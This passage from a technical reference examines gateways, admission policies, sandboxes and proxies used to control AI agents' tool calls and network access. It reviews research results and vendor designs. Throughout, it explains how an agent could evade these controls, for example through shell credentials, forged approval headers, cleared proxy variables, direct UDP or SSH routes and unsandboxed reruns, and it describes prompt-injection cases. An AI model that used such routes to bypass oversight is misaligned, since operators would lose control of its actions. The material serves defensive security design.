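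Uppala measured a median processing time of 1.5 milliseconds over 1,000 requests to list tools, and 4.4 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. A database lookup took up nearly all of this time. Uppala claims an overhead below 2 milliseconds per request, which is true of the median but not of the slowest 5%. The test ran on one machine without real network delays and did not time tool calls.

The design assumes that the token issuer and the tool registry are trustworthy. It doesn't cover an agent that delegates work to another agent with broader permissions. Within a permitted category, the proxy allows every tool with any arguments.

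### Checking argument values

Hiding the refund tool works for an analytics agent because it never needs that tool, but an operations agent does need `scale_service`. Suppose the operations agent calls `scale_service` for the checkout service with `replicas` set to 0, as in the scaling example from Podala Narasimha's paper. The agent's role permits the tool and the schema accepts any whole number, so the call succeeds and customers can't pay.

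The gateway has to read both arguments to stop this call. A rule might require at least two replicas for checkout but allow zero for a test service that nobody uses at night. Someone who knows the services has to write that rule, because the tool's name and schema don't specify how many replicas each service needs.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes controlling which tools an agent has from controlling each call and its argument values. The paper audits the public code of three widely used kits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three can limit the available tools, but by default none of them checks the model's argument values against a policy before running the tool. LlamaIndex, for example, looks up the tool the model named and runs it with whatever arguments the model supplied.

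The audit covers default behaviour, and developers can add their own checks. It examined specific versions of public code and no live services, so Stripe's hosted MCP server may make checks it didn't cover. Even so, an organisation shouldn't assume that its agent framework has already checked the arguments in the calls that reach the gateway.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrates the problem with a simulated shop, in which a fixed model output asks to change the shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal code made the change. The author's own control, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's list. ScopeGate makes these checks in order:

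1. The policy must include the tool.
2. Restricted arguments must have permitted values.
3. A payment must be a valid number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If the policy requires it, an action with side effects must come with a key that prevents accidental repetition.

The gateway refuses a call on any failure or error. The operator must write the policy where the model can't change it, because text that can corrupt a call could otherwise also corrupt the list the gateway checks the call against.

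In the paper's tests, ScopeGate blocked 48 unauthorised calls designed to slip past it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised attempts by a model that was told the reasons for each refusal over 40 rounds, and it allowed all 10 legitimate calls. The tests were small, and ScopeGate's author designed them. ScopeGate ran inside the application in these tests, although the paper also proposes placing it in a gateway.

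An earlier version let through a payment whose amount was not a number, because it checked only whether the amount exceeded the maximum. The current version checks that the amount is within the allowed range. This rule would still be wrong for `scale_service`, because the range starts at zero and a limit on replicas needs a minimum above zero as well as a maximum.

Microsoft's *MCP Governance Policies* describes a proxy that checks arguments with text patterns. A sample policy blocks database queries that contain `DROP`, `DELETE`, `TRUNCATE` or `ALTER`. This blocklist is simple to write, but it would permit an `UPDATE` that overwrites every row of a table and refuse a harmless search for the word "delete".

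The order of the rules also matters, since the proxy applies the first one that matches. Another sample policy allows `read_file` if the path doesn't contain words such as "credentials", and ends with a rule that allows every other tool. Microsoft doesn't explain what happens when the tool matches but the condition fails. If the proxy moves on to the next rule, the final one would permit the read that the condition was meant to prevent. A policy that ends by denying everything else is safe in either case, so operators should prefer it and test the rules with calls that ought to fail.

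### Changed descriptions, results and logs

Tool descriptions go into the model's prompt, so a server that changes a description can influence the agent after someone has approved the tool. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, addresses this by pinning each tool. The gateway stores a cryptographic hash of the tool's description and another of its schema. A hash is a short value that changes when the text changes, so the gateway can later check whether the tool still matches the approved version.

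The draft's security scanner raises a critical alert when either hash changes, but a separate component that compares tool lists rates a changed description as informational. An operator who filters that component's alerts by severity could miss new text that redirects the agent. The same component accepts the first list it receives as its baseline, so pinning is useful only if someone has reviewed that list. Pinning also can't detect new code behind an unchanged description.

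Before the agent receives a result, the gateway scans it for passwords and keys, personal data, URLs that contain sensitive data, and text that resembles instructions to a model. The operator can have the gateway block a suspicious result, redact it, or let it through and log it. Pattern matching will miss some reworded instructions. The tool has already run by the time the gateway scans its result, so blocking the result of `scale_service` doesn't restore the old number of replicas. An agent that receives an error instead of the result may repeat the call.

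For each tool call, the gateway logs the time, the agent, the tool, the arguments, the decision and the reason. This is better evidence than an LLM gateway's record of a proposed call, because it shows the request the harness sent to the server. But the result is still the server's own report of what it did. The logged arguments may also contain sensitive data.

Some defaults in the draft conflict with its stated principle of failing closed. An empty allowlist permits every tool except those on a separate deny list, so if an operator forgets to fill it in, the gateway allows tools by default instead of denying them. If the gateway can't reach the public database of software vulnerabilities, it logs an error and returns an empty result. The draft labels this as failing closed, but software that reads only the result would treat the tool server as having no known vulnerabilities.

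### Combined actions and the single chokepoint

An agent can cause harm through a series of calls that are each acceptable on their own. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company. The paper proposes a gateway that records the types of action taken in a session and refuses any call that would complete a forbidden combination.

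Muruaga tested these rules on InjecAgent, a public collection of simulated attacks. With a complete list of forbidden combinations, the rules blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. With one pair missing from the list, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded. Of another 510 attacks, which cause harm directly, 60.4% succeeded even with the complete list, because they used single permitted actions that only a check of the arguments could catch. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated but legitimate office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, the rules lowered the agent's completion rate by 13.9 percentage points under strict enforcement, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human could approve some of the refused calls.

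Muruaga calls the gateway "the single chokepoint for action execution" and argues that the model therefore can't bypass it by writing different text. This is right, since nothing the model writes can change a decision that separate software makes from a fixed policy. Muruaga also concludes that an action the gateway refuses never reaches the backend, the service that would carry it out, but this is true only if the agent has no other route there.

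The paper assumes this condition without testing it. Its threat model says an attacker can't compromise the gateway and its supporting systems, forge signatures, or operate across sessions. It doesn't rule out reaching the backend by another path, and it lets the attacker take over a tool server, which may well have its own connection to the backend. In the AgentDojo tests, Muruaga put the controls inside the benchmark's tool loop, so the results don't show what happens when an agent can act outside that loop. Mellafe Zuvic states the condition explicitly, claiming protection only as long as every call with side effects passes through the control.

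If the gateway blocks a call to scale the checkout service to zero, an agent that also has a shell with a Kubernetes command-line client and a working credential can do the same thing with one command that never reaches the gateway. Whether the agent can bypass the gateway therefore depends on the network and credentials around it. An organisation can keep the credential off the agent's machine, for example by using an open-source gateway that attaches credentials to tool calls, or have the receiving API reject callers other than the gateway.

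### What the gateway misses

Local MCP servers are easy to overlook because the client starts them itself. Microsoft's proxy can check calls to a local server on the same machine if the user launches the server through the proxy. But anyone who can edit the client's configuration, which may include the agent, can start the server directly. The proxy would then not check the local server's file edit (action 4 in the earlier list).

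A harness's built-in tools, such as Codex's shell, don't use MCP, so a tool gateway can't see or stop the shell command that calls the company's API (6), the package download (8) or the push over SSH (9). If an organisation controls its MCP tools strictly but leaves the shell unrestricted, an agent blocked from an MCP tool may use the shell instead.

The gateway also doesn't control the requests that a tool server makes while handling a call. A tool that creates a support ticket might send the ticket's text to an outside translation service, while the gateway receives only a successful result. The release candidate for the new revision of the Model Context Protocol documents standard fields for trace identifiers, which let operators match related records from different programs (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the server passes these identifiers on, they can help an investigator connect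 a tool call with later requests, but they can't stop those requests.

A gateway may also leave some MCP messages unchecked. According to Microsoft's guide, its proxy intercepts only `tools/call` messages and passes all other MCP traffic through unchanged. The proxy therefore doesn't filter the tool list, so the model still sees tools that the policy forbids. It also doesn't check `resources/read`, the method clients use to fetch files and other data from a server. If a server offers the same file through a tool and as a resource, a path rule for `read_file` doesn't stop a client from fetching the file as a resource. The 2026 headers make this easier to fix, because clients must put the resource's address in `Mcp-Name`, where a gateway can apply the same path rule.

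Even a `tools/call` message can contain data outside its arguments. Under the 2026 revision, a server that needs more information during a call, such as a confirmation, returns a question. The client then repeats the call with the answer in a separate field, which a gateway that checks only `arguments` would miss. Operators should find out which methods and fields their gateway inspects, and configure it to refuse any method the policy doesn't cover.

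## API gateways: control at the service that receives the call

An agent with a shell and a working credential can bypass a tool gateway, but the service that receives its command can still refuse it. An API gateway applies this kind of control to an organisation's own HTTP APIs. Because it is on the receiving side, it can apply the same checks whether the agent sent the request through an MCP server, a script or a browser.

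### One request through the gateway

Suppose a coding agent is testing a fix to a shop's billing code, and one of its shell commands asks the company's live API for a refund (action 6 in the earlier list):

```
POST /v1/orders/8841/refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: api.example.com
Authorization: Bearer (the caller's token)

{"amount": 40, "reason": "duplicate charge"}
```

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes official guidance on protecting such APIs, which it last updated in March 2026. Chandramouli and Butcher (2025), in *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems*, set out the checks that every request should pass. A gateway that follows them could handle the refund like this:

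1. Match the route. The gateway decrypts the request and looks up its method and path among the APIs it serves. This one belongs to the refund service. If nothing matches, the gateway refuses the request.
2. Verify the caller's token. The gateway checks the token's signature and expiry date. Every API call involves at least two identities, the software making the call and the user behind it, and the gateway should establish both. Often an API key identifies the software and a separate token identifies the user.
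3. Authorise the action. The gateway asks an authorisation service whether this software may call the refund endpoint and whether this user may refund order 8841.
4. Apply limits. The gateway refuses the request if the caller has sent too many.
5. Validate the request. The gateway compares the body with the API's published schema, which might require a positive amount below a maximum and no unexpected fields.
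6. Forward the request to a running copy of the refund service, then check the response on its way back.

Validation comes after the identity checks because its error messages can reveal information. A stranger who gets a "username already taken" error, for example, learns that the account exists. General defences, such as a filter for known attack patterns, can run before step 2 because they don't depend on the company's data.

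Chandramouli and Butcher distinguish quotas from rate limits. A quota caps usage over a long period, such as a month, and often determines the customer's bill. A rate limit protects the service from overload and should cover a short period. For example, 24,000 requests a day and 83 requests every five minutes allow almost the same daily total. An agent stuck in a loop at 20 requests a second would exhaust the daily limit in 20 minutes and could make no more requests until the next day. The five-minute limit would stop it after about four seconds and let it continue once the period ended.

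The amount check in step 5 resembles a tool gateway's rule on argument values, but it applies to every caller, including those that don't use MCP. The response check matters for agents too, because whatever the API returns may enter the prompt and go to the model provider. A gateway can remove fields that the caller has no permission to see. If each field needs its own decision, a response with five fields takes six authorisation decisions instead of one. Chandramouli and Butcher expect only sophisticated organisations to do this, and only where the risk is highest.

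### Inbound and outbound traffic

LLM gateways are easy to confuse with API gateways because they run many of the same steps. In *The Illustrated Primer to GenAI Networking*, Foster says that API gateways apply policy to traffic entering a cluster, while AI gateways apply it to traffic leaving. Foster, who co-chairs a Kubernetes working group on AI gateways, uses "AI gateway" mainly for what this reference calls an LLM gateway.

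An organisation has more control over inbound calls than outbound ones. It owns both the API gateway and the service that receives inbound calls, so it can define the schema and configure the service to reject callers that skipped the gateway. Outbound calls go to a service that another company runs. A model provider will normally accept a direct call from anyone with a valid key, however carefully the customer has set up its LLM gateway.

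An inbound gateway verifies the caller's credential, while an outbound gateway often attaches one that the caller never holds. Foster warns that if a rule adds an OpenAI token to everything that leaves the gateway, the token also goes out with a health check to an unrelated local service, where it may end up in a log. Chandramouli and Butcher describe a related risk, the confused deputy, in which one caller tricks the gateway into using another caller's credentials. They suggest running a separate gateway for each application, so that no gateway holds credentials for several applications.

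A traditional gateway sometimes needs to read the body of a request as well as its headers. The path and the token are enough to route the refund and identify the caller, but the amount is in the body. Foster therefore overstates the contrast with AI traffic by saying that traditional gateways find everything they need in the headers, whereas AI traffic puts it in the body. Chandramouli and Butcher class most header checks as basic protection and deeper inspection of the body as advanced, because it takes more processing time. A company with only the basic protections relies on the refund service to reject an absurd amount.

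The direction of traffic usually indicates where these products sit, but there are exceptions. A company that serves its own models receives AI traffic from its own applications. API gateway software can also handle outbound calls, and Chandramouli and Butcher recommend using such an egress gateway to exchange internal credentials for the ones an outside service expects.

### A rule that the Kubernetes API server enforces

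Kubernetes is the clearest example of why the receiving side is a strong place to control requests. Its API server receives requests to change the cluster, whoever sends them. The server is part of Kubernetes rather than a separate gateway product but, like a gateway, it authenticates, authorises and validates those requests.

Podala Narasimha gives an example of an admission policy, a rule that the API server applies to the content of a request before it accepts the change. Kubernetes permissions alone can allow or forbid scaling, but they can't allow scaling to two replicas while forbidding zero. The example policy covers two common types of workload and applies to accounts in a part of the cluster named `agents`. Those accounts may not:

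- change workloads in the parts of the cluster that hold its control components or the agents themselves
- delete a workload (the error message tells the agent to propose the change for review instead)
- set the number of replicas to zero

If the API server can't evaluate the policy, it refuses the request, so the policy fails closed.

An agent that avoids the tool gateway and calls the API server directly from its shell therefore gets the same refusal. Podala Narasimha deliberately puts the rule against scaling to zero in both the tool gateway and the API server. The tool gateway can block the call earlier and has more information about the session, while the agent can't avoid the API server's rule by taking another route.

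Podala Narasimha adds that the rule holds even if the agent uses a stolen token, but this depends on whose token it is, because the policy recognises agents by account name. If the agent finds an administrator's token in a settings file and uses it, the API server treats the request as the administrator's and doesn't apply the rule.

The same gap can occur in ordinary use. In Podala Narasimha's design, the tool servers have their own accounts in a different part of the cluster, so the example as printed wouldn't cover a change that an agent makes through a tool. The full architecture extends admission policies to the tool servers' accounts, and anyone who copies the example needs to do the same. A more cautious version would apply the rule to every account not on a short list of exemptions, so that a forgotten account is restricted by default. The paper reports no tests of the policy, so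 operators should test it with each account and each method of scaling that their agents could use.

### Calls that never reach the gateway

An API gateway has no comparable guarantee that every request will pass through it. Chandramouli and Butcher note that programs inside an organisation often call its services directly, because companies traditionally put the gateway at the edge of the network to handle outside callers. For example, a script on a developer's machine may be able to call the refund service at its internal address. That call would skip the gateway's checks, leaving only the refund service's own.

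The company can close this route by configuring the service to accept traffic only from the gateway. Alternatively, the gateway can attach a credential to each request it has checked, and the service can reject any request without that credential.

Organisations can also place a small gateway beside each running copy of a service. Chandramouli and Butcher strongly recommend this distributed design for organisations that put security first, because it puts the check very close to the service. A central gateway is easier to audit because there are fewer places to inspect, but when it fails, every API behind it becomes unavailable. When a distributed gateway fails, it usually affects only one team's services, but each team has more software to run.

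None of these designs protects an API that nobody has registered. According to Chandramouli and Butcher, most organisations' API inventories are incomplete, missing items such as test interfaces that never went through a security review and old versions that some callers still use. Coding agents may be more likely than customers to find these APIs, because old code and configuration files often contain their addresses.

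An API gateway doesn't receive calls to other companies' services, so it can't check or stop the shell command's request to a third party's API (7), the package download (8) or the push to an outside repository (9). It also may not cover the later effects of a request it has approved. If the refund service calls a payment provider to return the money, the inbound gateway has checked the request to the refund service but not the one to the provider.

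### Who is calling, and why

If the agent's shell uses the developer's token, the gateway can't distinguish the agent's refund from one the developer requested. Traffic patterns offer little help. Bot detection tools look for signs of automation, but Chandramouli and Butcher point out that checking whether the caller is human is irrelevant for the many APIs that exist for scripts to use. The rate limit can't separate the agent from the developer either, so a looping agent uses up its developer's allowance.

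The remedy is to give the agent its own identity. Podala Narasimha proposes exchanging the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent. The receiving service then permits only what both may do. If the user may issue refunds but the agent may only read orders, the agent can't issue a refund on the user's behalf. The log also records which of them made the call. This protection is lost if the user's original token remains in a file that the agent's shell can read.

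Tool servers can also hide the caller. If an MCP server calls the refund API with one shared account, the gateway sees only that account. It can't apply a particular user's or agent's permissions unless the server passes on their identity.

Even with perfect identification, the API gateway can't determine why the agent made the call. The refund request looks the same whether the agent is handling a real complaint or following instructions that an attacker planted in a support ticket. The `reason` field in the example doesn't settle the question, because the agent wrote it. An LLM gateway may have recorded the conversation that led to the call, and an investigator can compare the two gateways' logs afterwards, but the API gateway has to act on the call before then. Human reviewers handle doubtful cases, but Podala Narasimha notes that they add delay and may tire of approving requests.

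### Zuplo and Snowflake on API gateways

Vendors disagree about how useful API gateways are for controlling agents. Zuplo, which sells an API gateway, publishes *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, a guide to a list of ten security risks for AI agents from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). The guide argues that every tool call is ultimately an API request, so the gateway is already the enforcement point. It claims that a gateway can directly reduce at least half of the ten risks.

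This is largely right about the company's own APIs. The gateway can give each agent a key that works only for the endpoints it needs, and can reject out-of-range values however the request was made. But it is wrong as a claim about every tool call. A local MCP server can edit a file (4) without any API request, and a request to a third party reaches the company's gateway only if someone has routed it there. The guide itself places four of the ten risks mainly outside the gateway, including agents that run code unexpectedly.

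Zuplo's guide also suggests that the gateway refuse a `DELETE` request unless a header confirms that a human approved it. This check is too weak, because an agent that writes its own requests can add the header itself. The confirmation would need to come from a separate approval system, in a form that the agent can't forge or reuse.

*The Enterprise Guide to MCP Gateways* (2026), by the data platform company Snowflake, takes the opposite position, that traditional API gateways fail with AI agents. It argues that these gateways were built for predictable traffic between known systems, whereas an agent chooses its tools as it works and links calls across several systems. It says that an API gateway checks whether a client may use an endpoint, while an MCP gateway checks whether a particular agent may make a tool call with those parameters, for that user, at that moment.

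The format of MCP traffic supports part of this argument. All calls to a remote MCP server go to one address, so an API gateway that applies rules by URL can't tell a call to `scale_service` from a call to a harmless tool on the same server unless it also reads the MCP headers or the body. It won't detect a malicious change to a tool's description unless it parses the tool list. When an agent works across five companies' systems, each company's API gateway sees only the calls to that company's systems.

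Snowflake compares a good MCP gateway with a poor API gateway, which it describes as relying on static keys and fixed network addresses and controlling only endpoints and request rates. Chandramouli and Butcher already recommend short-lived tokens, permission checks for the individual user and object, and limits on field values in their guidelines. Snowflake also says that an MCP gateway's log should capture the agent's intent, but the gateway receives the agent's tool calls, not its reasons for making them.

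One of the figures Snowflake cites weakens its case. Salesforce reported sixfold growth in agents' use of Salesforce applications through MCP and command-line calls combined. A customer's MCP gateway wouldn't see the command-line calls, but Salesforce can check both kinds at its API.

Where to put the firmest rules depends largely on who owns the API. A company that owns the API should put them there, because they will also cover callers that don't use MCP, and it can use a tool gateway to add context. If another company owns the API, the customer can't put a gateway in front of it for all callers. A tool gateway may then be the best place to check the details of a call, although it covers only the calls that the agent makes through MCP.

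### What vendors mean by "AI gateway"

Product names are a poor guide to what a gateway does. Foster calls "AI gateway" an overloaded term, and sources use it in different ways. Kubernetes' *Announcing the AI Gateway Working Group* (2026) applies it to network gateways that enforce policy on AI traffic, generally built on the project's existing standard for configuring gateways, rather than to a separate product category. Lin (2026), in *LLM Gateway vs AI Gateway vs API Gateway*, uses it for a broad layer that covers model calls, tools and internal APIs. Lin writes for API7, which sells such a product and whose team created the open-source API gateway Apache APISIX. APISIX can forward requests to model providers with its `ai-proxy` plugin, so the same program can work as an API gateway or an LLM gateway.

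Microsoft uses the name "AI gateway" for two things. One is a set of features in Azure API Management, including its MCP features, which Microsoft describes as an extension of the existing API gateway and not a separate offering. InfoQ's *Azure API Management Adds Dedicated AI Gateway Tier* (2026) reports that the company has also released a preview of a separate tier with that name, organised around models and tools, while the older tiers keep their AI features. One engineer responded to the launch by describing four months of production use, which could only have been of the older features.

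In the older tiers, a company can limit an application's subscription to a chosen set of APIs. InfoQ found that in the preview, a single access key works for every model and tool on the gateway. A leaked key could therefore do more damage after a team moves to the tier designed for AI.

A buyer learns more about a product by asking which traffic the organisation will route to it and which parts of each message it will parse than by looking at its name. A company that sends only model calls to an "AI gateway" is using it as an LLM gateway, even if the product can also filter MCP tools.

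The overlap can also create a second way into the same service. Microsoft lets customers expose any REST API they manage in API Management as an MCP server, with each API operation becoming a tool. The refund operation would then be available both at its original path and as a tool. Zuplo's product sends such tool calls back through the gateway's ordinary routes, so the same checks apply to both. With any other product, an operator should send a forbidden refund request both ways and confirm that the gateway refuses each one.

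## Forward proxies: control over outbound connections

A forward proxy can control outgoing requests that the company's API gateway never receives, such as a shell command's call to a third-party API (action 7 in the earlier list) or a package download from a public registry (action 8). It can cover far more destinations than the other three intermediaries, but it usually has much less information about each request.

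### One HTTPS request through the proxy

Suppose the agent runs `npm install`, and npm, the package manager, has the company's proxy in its settings. It needs a file from `https://registry.npmjs.org`.

1. npm connects to the proxy and asks for a tunnel:

```
CONNECT registry.npmjs.org:443 HTTP/1.1
Host: registry.npmjs.org:443
Proxy-Authorization: Basic (the agent's proxy credential)
```

2. The proxy checks the credential, if it requires one, and compares the host and port with its allowlist.
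3. If the destination isn't on the list, the proxy returns an error and npm gets no connection. Otherwise, the proxy looks up the registry's address and opens a connection to it over TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic and SSH.
4. The proxy returns a success code. According to MDN's *CONNECT request method*, any code in the 200s means that the proxy has switched to tunnel mode.
5. npm and the registry set up TLS through the tunnel, and npm checks the registry's certificate as it would without a proxy.
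6. npm sends its encrypted request, and the proxy copies bytes in both directions until the tunnel closes.

The proxy makes its decision once, in step 2. After that, the client can send any number of requests through the same tunnel. The proxy can close a tunnel that stays open too long or carries too much data, but it can't refuse one request and allow the next.

The request also has no field for choosing between sets of rules. The IETF draft on proxying notes that one server therefore can't host several distinct proxy services. An organisation that wants different rules for different agents has to give each agent its own credential or its own proxy address.

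### What a tunnel can carry

A forward proxy copies a tunnel's bytes without interpreting them, so the client can use any protocol that runs over TCP. MDN gives SSH and the file transfer protocol FTP as examples. If Git is set up to use the tunnel and the proxy permits port 22, the push over SSH (9) can pass through an HTTP proxy. The proxy can then identify the host that received the push and roughly how much data it contained, but not the repository or files.

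MDN advises operators to restrict CONNECT to known ports or a list of safe destinations, because a tunnel can carry almost anything. Spammers, for example, can relay email through a loosely configured proxy. http.dev, a reference site on HTTP, adds that outsiders can use an open proxy to scan an internal network, and that production proxies restrict CONNECT to port 443 or to approved destinations.

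A port number doesn't guarantee a protocol, since a server's owner can run SSH on port 443, so port rules work best alongside host rules. Operators should also check what a host entry without a port means. In Claude Code's network settings, according to Anthropic, it permits every port on that host.

### What TLS interception adds

A proxy that intercepts TLS accepts the CONNECT request, then impersonates the registry by presenting its own certificate for `registry.npmjs.org`. If npm trusts the company's certificate authority, the proxy opens a second TLS connection to the real registry and reads the traffic between npm and the registry.

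| Information | Without interception | With interception |
|---|---|---|
| Host and port | Yes, as the client gives them | Yes |
| Amount and timing of data | Yes, for the whole tunnel | Yes, for each request |
| HTTP method and path | No | Yes |
| Headers, including API keys | No | Yes |
| Bodies of requests and responses | No | Yes |
| Files the client encrypted before sending | Only their approximate size | Only their size |
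| The tool call that caused the request | No | No, unless the client reports it |

When the proxy intercepts a connection, npm can no longer check the registry's certificate, so the proxy has to do it. If the proxy doesn't check properly, it could connect every client to an impostor. The proxy also handles passwords and keys in readable form. Anyone who steals the private key of its certificate authority can impersonate any website to the machines that trust that authority.

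Some clients reject the substitute certificate. Several programming languages come with their own trust lists, so a program may reject the proxy's certificate even though the operating system trusts it. An administrator can fix this by adding the proxy's certificate authority to those lists. Other programs use certificate pinning, which means they accept only a particular certificate or key for a given server, so adding the authority doesn't help. Interception also fails if the server requires a client certificate, because the proxy doesn't have the client's private key.

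Agent platforms can have the same problem with their own traffic. Aviatrix, which sells network security software, warns that if a proxy intercepts everything a hosted agent on Microsoft's cloud sends, the platform's requests for identity tokens and container images break. Its product leaves traffic to those destinations encrypted and can decrypt the agent's tool calls. Aviatrix has an interest in making the alternatives look difficult, but such exemptions are common. For each exempt destination, the proxy can see only what the table's middle column lists.

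### Encrypted server names

In March 2026 the IETF published *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues), the standard for hiding server names. It changes the ClientHello, the first message a client sends in a TLS connection. The client prepares two versions of the message. The inner version contains the real name and is encrypted with a public key that the site's hosting provider publishes, usually through DNS. The outer version contains only a public name that belongs to the provider. An observer learns which provider the client is contacting but not which of the provider's sites. The server's address or an unencrypted DNS lookup can still reveal the site.

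This changes little for a proxy that the client is configured to use, because the client still has to name its destination in the CONNECT request. But the proxy loses a useful check, because it can no longer compare that name with the one in the ClientHello.

The extension is a bigger problem for a proxy that receives redirected traffic and has no CONNECT request to read. If the proxy filters by the name in the ClientHello, it finds only the provider's public name. It can then only block or allow all the sites that share that name, which may be thousands of unrelated sites.

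Interception still works if the client trusts the proxy. Rescorla and colleagues explain that a proxy without support for the extension ignores it and answers under the provider's public name. If the client accepts the proxy's certificate for that name, it can retry without the extension; otherwise, the connection fails. The standard also suggests that companies could turn the extension off on machines they manage, but this works only for software that follows company policy. That may include browsers but not scripts with their own TLS libraries.

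### HTTP, SOCKS and transparent proxies

Forward proxies differ in how traffic reaches them and how they learn its destination. SOCKS, whose current version is SOCKS5, is an older and simpler protocol than HTTP proxying and was designed to relay any kind of connection. A transparent proxy, which the IETF calls an interception proxy, receives traffic that the network has redirected to it.

| | HTTP proxy | SOCKS5 proxy | Transparent proxy |
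|---|---|---|---|
| How traffic reaches it | The client's settings | The client's settings | A network rule |
| How it learns the destination | A host and port, or a full URL for unencrypted HTTP | A host or numeric address, and a port | The numeric address, and the TLS server name if visible |
| What it can carry | HTTP, and other TCP protocols in a tunnel | Any TCP protocol, and optionally UDP | Whatever the rule redirects |
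| What it misses | Programs that ignore the settings | Programs that ignore the settings | Traffic the rule doesn't match |

A SOCKS5 client may resolve the destination's host name itself and send the proxy only the IP address. An allowlist of host names can't match an IP address, so the proxy should either refuse requests that use one or have separate rules for them.

OpenAI's Codex has a network proxy that supports HTTP and SOCKS5. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026), an independent guide, describes two modes. Full mode permits all HTTP methods and SOCKS5. Limited mode, for read-only work, permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which aren't supposed to change anything on the server. Limited mode also disables SOCKS5 because the proxy can't check whether an operation inside an encrypted tunnel is read-only. HTTPS over CONNECT also hides the method, so Codex needs its optional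 TLS interception to enforce the method limit on most websites.

### SSH, UDP and name lookups

An HTTP proxy doesn't automatically receive all of a machine's traffic. SSH normally connects straight to its destination, so the push in the example (9) skips the proxy if the network allows a direct connection. If the network blocks direct connections, the push fails unless it goes through a tunnel.

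Claude Code does this for Git. According to Anthropic, a push over SSH from Claude Code's sandbox works on Linux once the user has allowed the host on port 22. On macOS it fails even for an allowed host, because the tunnel can't authenticate to the proxy. Anthropic suggests changing the repository's address to HTTPS. A user who has to keep SSH can exempt Git's network commands from the sandbox, but those commands can then reach any host.

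Web traffic can also use UDP, a protocol that sends separate packets instead of a continuous stream. HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP, runs over a UDP-based protocol called QUIC, which an ordinary CONNECT tunnel can't carry. http.dev explains that a newer method, CONNECT-UDP, lets an HTTP proxy relay QUIC traffic, but both the client and the proxy must support it. Many organisations block outgoing UDP instead, and browsers and most other web clients then fall back to an older version of HTTP over TCP. Users lose a little speed, but the traffic still goes through the proxy. If the network permits direct UDP, a program can use HTTP/3 to bypass the proxy.

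Whether the proxy handles name lookups (10) depends on the client. A program that uses an HTTP proxy can send the host name in its CONNECT request and leave the lookup to the proxy. An agent that reaches the internet only in this way may not need an outside DNS service. Programs that connect directly use the machine's DNS settings, and the HTTP proxy has no record of those lookups. If a program sends its lookups over HTTPS through the proxy, the proxy sees a tunnel to a DNS service but can't read the names without interception.

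### Programs that ignore the proxy settings

An environment variable such as `HTTPS_PROXY` is text that a program receives when it starts, and the program can ignore it. curl, npm and Git over HTTPS read it, while plain `ssh` and most database drivers don't, as Anthropic notes. A script can also clear the variable or add a host to `NO_PROXY`, a list of destinations that programs should contact directly.

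A program that ignores the proxy variable can bypass the proxy only if it has another route out. On an ordinary laptop, a database driver that ignores the variable connects directly and leaves no entry in the proxy's log. Claude Code's sandbox combines this cooperative routing with enforced routing. On Linux, the same driver fails to connect, even if its destination is on the allowlist, because each command runs in a separate network environment with no connection to the outside. On macOS, the operating system by default blocks a sandboxed command's connections to anything except the proxy.

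A program that uses the proxy gets a 403 response when its destination isn't on the list, so the refusal is clear. A program that tries to connect directly gets an error such as "network is unreachable", which a developer may mistake for an outage and try to fix by turning off the sandbox.

### Which processes coding agents exempt

Claude Code's network restrictions apply to shell commands and the processes they start. The sandbox is off by default. When it is on, these parts of a session remain outside it, according to Anthropic:

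- the built-in tools for reading and editing files, fetching web pages and searching the web, which follow separate permission rules
- local MCP servers, which run with the user's full access
- hooks, which are commands that Claude Code starts automatically at set points, and other helper programs
- any commands that the user's settings exclude

An administrator's list of three allowed domains therefore doesn't restrict the web-fetching tool. It doesn't restrict the local MCP server's request to an outside API (5) either. Codex's sandbox, which Bolin described, likewise leaves MCP servers to enforce their own limits. Anthropic's remedy is to run the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine, so that one boundary surrounds all of these parts.

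The default settings favour getting work done over containment. If the sandbox can't start, for example because the machine runs Windows directly, Claude Code runs the commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude can ask to rerun it outside. Depending on the permission settings, a person or a separate model reviews that request, or it goes through without a prompt. Administrators can change both behaviours with `failIfUnavailable` and `allowUnsandboxedCommands`.

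A company can also use its own proxy with Claude Code in two ways. If it sets `HTTPS_PROXY` to its proxy's address, Claude Code checks its own allowlist and then passes permitted connections to the company's proxy. If it replaces the built-in proxy, Claude Code's domain rules no longer apply to traffic sent to the replacement, so the replacement must do all the filtering.

GitLab, a platform for storing and building code, uses Anthropic's open-source sandbox software for its own agents. According to GitLab, the sandbox always allows connections to four destinations: the machine itself, the host that runs the agent's container, the company's GitLab site, and GitLab's agent service. Other destinations need approval. If the software is missing from the agent's container image, or the job lacks permission to create isolated environments, the agent runs without network restrictions, and the only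 sign may be a warning in the job's log.

GitLab 19.6 added an option to stop the job in that case. The option relies on finding the sandbox program inside the job, so GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own image or setup script. In the guide's Japanese edition, GitLab adds that setup scripts run before the sandbox starts and can read the tokens of the user who triggered the job. For custom images, it suggests using firewall rules on the machine that runs the job instead, which are safer because a project can't remove them by changing its image.

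### Microsoft Foundry's egress policy

Microsoft Foundry is a cloud platform for building and running agents. Imam (2026), in *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, describes a Foundry feature that applies destination rules to agents that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft released the feature as a preview in September 2026 for development and evaluation, not production.

In Imam's example, an agent that processes invoices needs two APIs, one for payments and one for suppliers. A document might contain an unfamiliar upload link, or a new software library might contact an address the developers didn't expect. A check inside the agent's own HTTP code covers only the calls that use that code. The egress policy is part of the agent's definition on the platform, so it also covers a library's calls.

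The policy is an ordered list of rules. The example has one rule to allow each API's exact host name and a default action of `Deny` for everything else. In the policy's Audit mode, the team runs the agent with test data and observes which destinations it contacts. In Enforced mode, the platform blocks the destinations that the policy denies.

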